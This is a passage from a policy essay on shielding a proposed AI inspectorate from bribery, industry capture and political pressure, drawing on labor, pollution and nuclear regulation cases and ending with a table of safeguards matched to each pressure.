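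The company filed a complaint, and prosecutors charged her with receiving stolen correspondence and breaching professional secrecy. A court in Annecy convicted her in December 2015 and gave her a suspended fine of €3,500. In 2018 France's highest court of appeal set aside the conviction and sent the case back for a new hearing, because parliament had since passed a law protecting whistleblowers.

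The secrecy duty in Article 15 can leave an inspector with no safe way to reveal that a company is working against her. AI inspectors would probably have even stricter secrecy rules, so they would need a clear exception for evidence of pressure on the inspectorate. The exception could name who may receive this evidence, such as a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman, so that a legitimate complaint would not make trade secrets public.

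### Governments that stop inspecting

A government can also weaken oversight without pressuring individual inspectors, by abolishing the inspectorate or suspending inspections. Georgia abolished its labor inspectorate in 2006 as part of a deregulation program. It rebuilt the service in stages from 2015 and gave it full powers only in 2021. Ukraine imposed several moratoriums on business inspections from 2014 and suspended most labor inspections after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. War makes inspections dangerous and employers desperate, but the earlier moratoriums were meant to help business. The ILO's Committee of Experts has repeatedly criticized limits of this kind in states that ratified Convention No. 81, as Ukraine has.

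Some of these reforms respond to a real grievance. Indian employers complained for decades of "inspector raj", in which an inspector could find some violation in almost any factory and offer to overlook it for money. This is easy when nobody can fully obey the rules. In 2014 the government began using a computer system to pick workplaces and assign inspectors, who must upload their reports within 72 hours. New labor codes, in force since November 2025, rename inspectors "inspector-cum-facilitators" and keep random selection.

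Choosing the inspector at random makes corruption harder, because neither side can count on meeting the other again. Choosing the workplace at random has a greater drawback, because inspectors visit fewer of the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that doubled the rate of pollution inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. The paper estimates that a visit chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one. So officials knew where the worst plants were, even in a state where auditors were passing most of the plants that broke the limits.

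An AI inspectorate could easily separate these choices. Suppose it sends out the 29 visiting inspectors from the earlier staffing estimate in teams of six, drawn at random. A developer that has bribed one inspector would have about a one-in-five chance (6 ÷ 29) of getting that person on its next visit, and the other five could still write up what they see. Inspectors would still decide which records to examine, and the inspectorate could still send an extra team when it had a tip.

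### The American testing center

The Commerce Department's testing center is the closest thing the United States has to an AI inspectorate. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former officials who said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in. It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

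The informal arrangement followed a more open one. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

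The case for the move is reasonable. The center cannot act on what it finds, so bad results need to quickly reach someone who can, and the White House held back several models this year. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press think the center might also gain influence and money by moving closer to the president. The center could use both, since it has $10 million and a full inspectorate for a dozen developers might cost about $62 million a year.

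Critics worry that officials could alter or soften findings to please the AI industry or suit the administration's politics. No public evidence shows this has happened, but outsiders could hardly tell if the center does not publish its results. In Brazil, the defenders and the judge could challenge the takeover of the JBS case because there was a lawyer's signed opinion and a numbered decision from the minister. An informal request to report to someone leaves much less to challenge.

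The people in charge also have to promote American AI. In October President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and gave him the task of coordinating the government's efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. That gives him a reason to dislike a test result that delays the country's strongest model. Most industrial regulators avoid this conflict by separating promotion from safety. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

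### The pull of a few companies

AI companies could also capture their inspectors through the other routes. Many of the people who test models used to work for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American center's predecessor in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

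Hiring some inspectors from AI developers is probably unavoidable, because until recently few people outside the companies had ever worked on a frontier model. Former employees also know where a company would hide something. Movement from the inspectorate to developers is more worrying, since an evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has the same motive to be lenient that Tabakovic and Wollmann found in patent examiners. A waiting period of a year or two would weaken that motive, but researchers whose knowledge would be out of date by the end of it may refuse the public job. The inspectorate could pay former inspectors a salary during the wait. If one in five of 75 specialists left each year, a one-year paid wait would add about $7.5 million to the annual budget.

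Overseers depend on company information more in AI than in aviation. Government testers see only what a developer chooses to send, and METR's team at OpenAI relied on the company's computing credits and model. That does not make the findings wrong, but a developer could end an investigation early by withdrawing the computing.

Pressure can also come from a government's own interest in a few companies. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The following month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government can buy a company's products and still test them honestly, as armies do with aircraft, but when only three companies have the strongest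 models, a harsh finding about one hurts a supplier that the state would struggle to replace.

AI companies may sincerely want a government tester to be better funded and still prefer that it have little power. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the American center, according to the Associated Press. Developers gain when customers trust a government test, and OpenAI's proposal would not let the center block a release.

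### Inspection as a weapon

Capture can make inspectors too soft, but a government could also use them to hurt a company it dislikes, and unannounced visits would suit that purpose well. In August 2014, after Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, Russia's consumer protection agency found hygiene violations at McDonald's restaurants in Moscow and closed several of them. In February 2023, Indian tax officials spent three days in the BBC's offices in Delhi and Mumbai, weeks after the broadcaster had released a documentary critical of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In both countries, officials had the legal power to inspect and said they were applying the ordinary rules.

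American AI companies have reason to worry that the government would use inspections against its critics. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after a disagreement about military uses, and the White House has decided which customers could use some new models. If the same administration had inspectors, it could send them to critics far more often than to friends. A raid during a share sale or before a major release could hurt a company even if the inspectors found nothing. The inspectors would also learn about the company's customers and about staff who had criticized the government.

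Political pressure on inspectors is the best argument for private evaluators, because ministers cannot order them to inspect a company. The design of an inspectorate can also limit this pressure. If a published rule sets the number of visits and a lottery picks the dates, a company that receives twelve visits while its rivals receive four can show a judge that something is wrong. Inspectors would need a written reason for any extra visit. They could keep the reason sealed to protect an informant, but would have to show it to a court. Strict limits on what inspectors may copy and pass to other agencies would make the visits less useful for spying.

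Favoritism is harder to detect than persecution, because the favored company does not complain. Its rivals might complain if the inspectorate published how many visits each developer had received and how many of its violations remained open.

### Matching safeguards to pressures

The table sets out which safeguard helps against each kind of pressure, and where it falls short.

| Pressure | Safeguard | Weakness |
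|---|---|---|
| Bribes and extortion | Teams, random assignment of inspectors, notices that nobody can delete | A small staff soon know each other well |
| Hope of a job at a developer | Permanent posts, a paid waiting period, a ban on shares | Some experts will not apply |
| Dependence on company information | Own computing, required records, records held by others | Engineers must still explain the systems |
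| A minister who overrules a finding | Automatic publication, written reasons, review by a court | Informal requests leave no decision to review |
| Budget cuts and suspended visits | Fees from developers, a minimum number of visits in the statute | The legislature can change the law |
| Visits used to punish or favor | Random dates, published counts, written reasons for extra visits | Inspectors can be harsher at one company than another |

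Job security matters in most of these cases, but it would be hard to guarantee for the leaders of an American inspectorate. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent. The Supreme Court has since let him remove members of other such bodies while their lawsuits continued. A law that relied on a fixed term for the chief inspector might therefore give little protection.

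A rule making publication automatic would be sturdier. If the law gave the inspectorate 30 days to publish each upheld violation, with trade secrets removed, a minister who wanted to hide one would have to break the law visibly, and anyone could ask a court to enforce the deadline. This is roughly how the prosecutors won against Marinho. Some findings should be exempt for a time. For example, a fault that lets users get help with a biological weapon should stay secret until the company has fixed it. Officials could stretch that exception, so a court or legislative committee would have to check the delayed cases.

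Fees on developers could protect the inspectors' budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, which must pay whether or not they like its findings. With only a dozen developers, though, a few companies would supply nearly all the money, and they would surely lobby the legislature about the rate. Setting the fee by a formula, such as a share of spending on computing, would give them fewer occasions to bargain.

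Informal pressure remains the hardest to deal with. The law could require inspectors to log every contact about an open case from a minister's office, or from a company outside the normal procedure, and to send the log to the legislature. Some officials would use private phones to avoid being logged. But an inspector who refused such a call could cite a legal duty, and one who received a threat would have a lawful way to report it.
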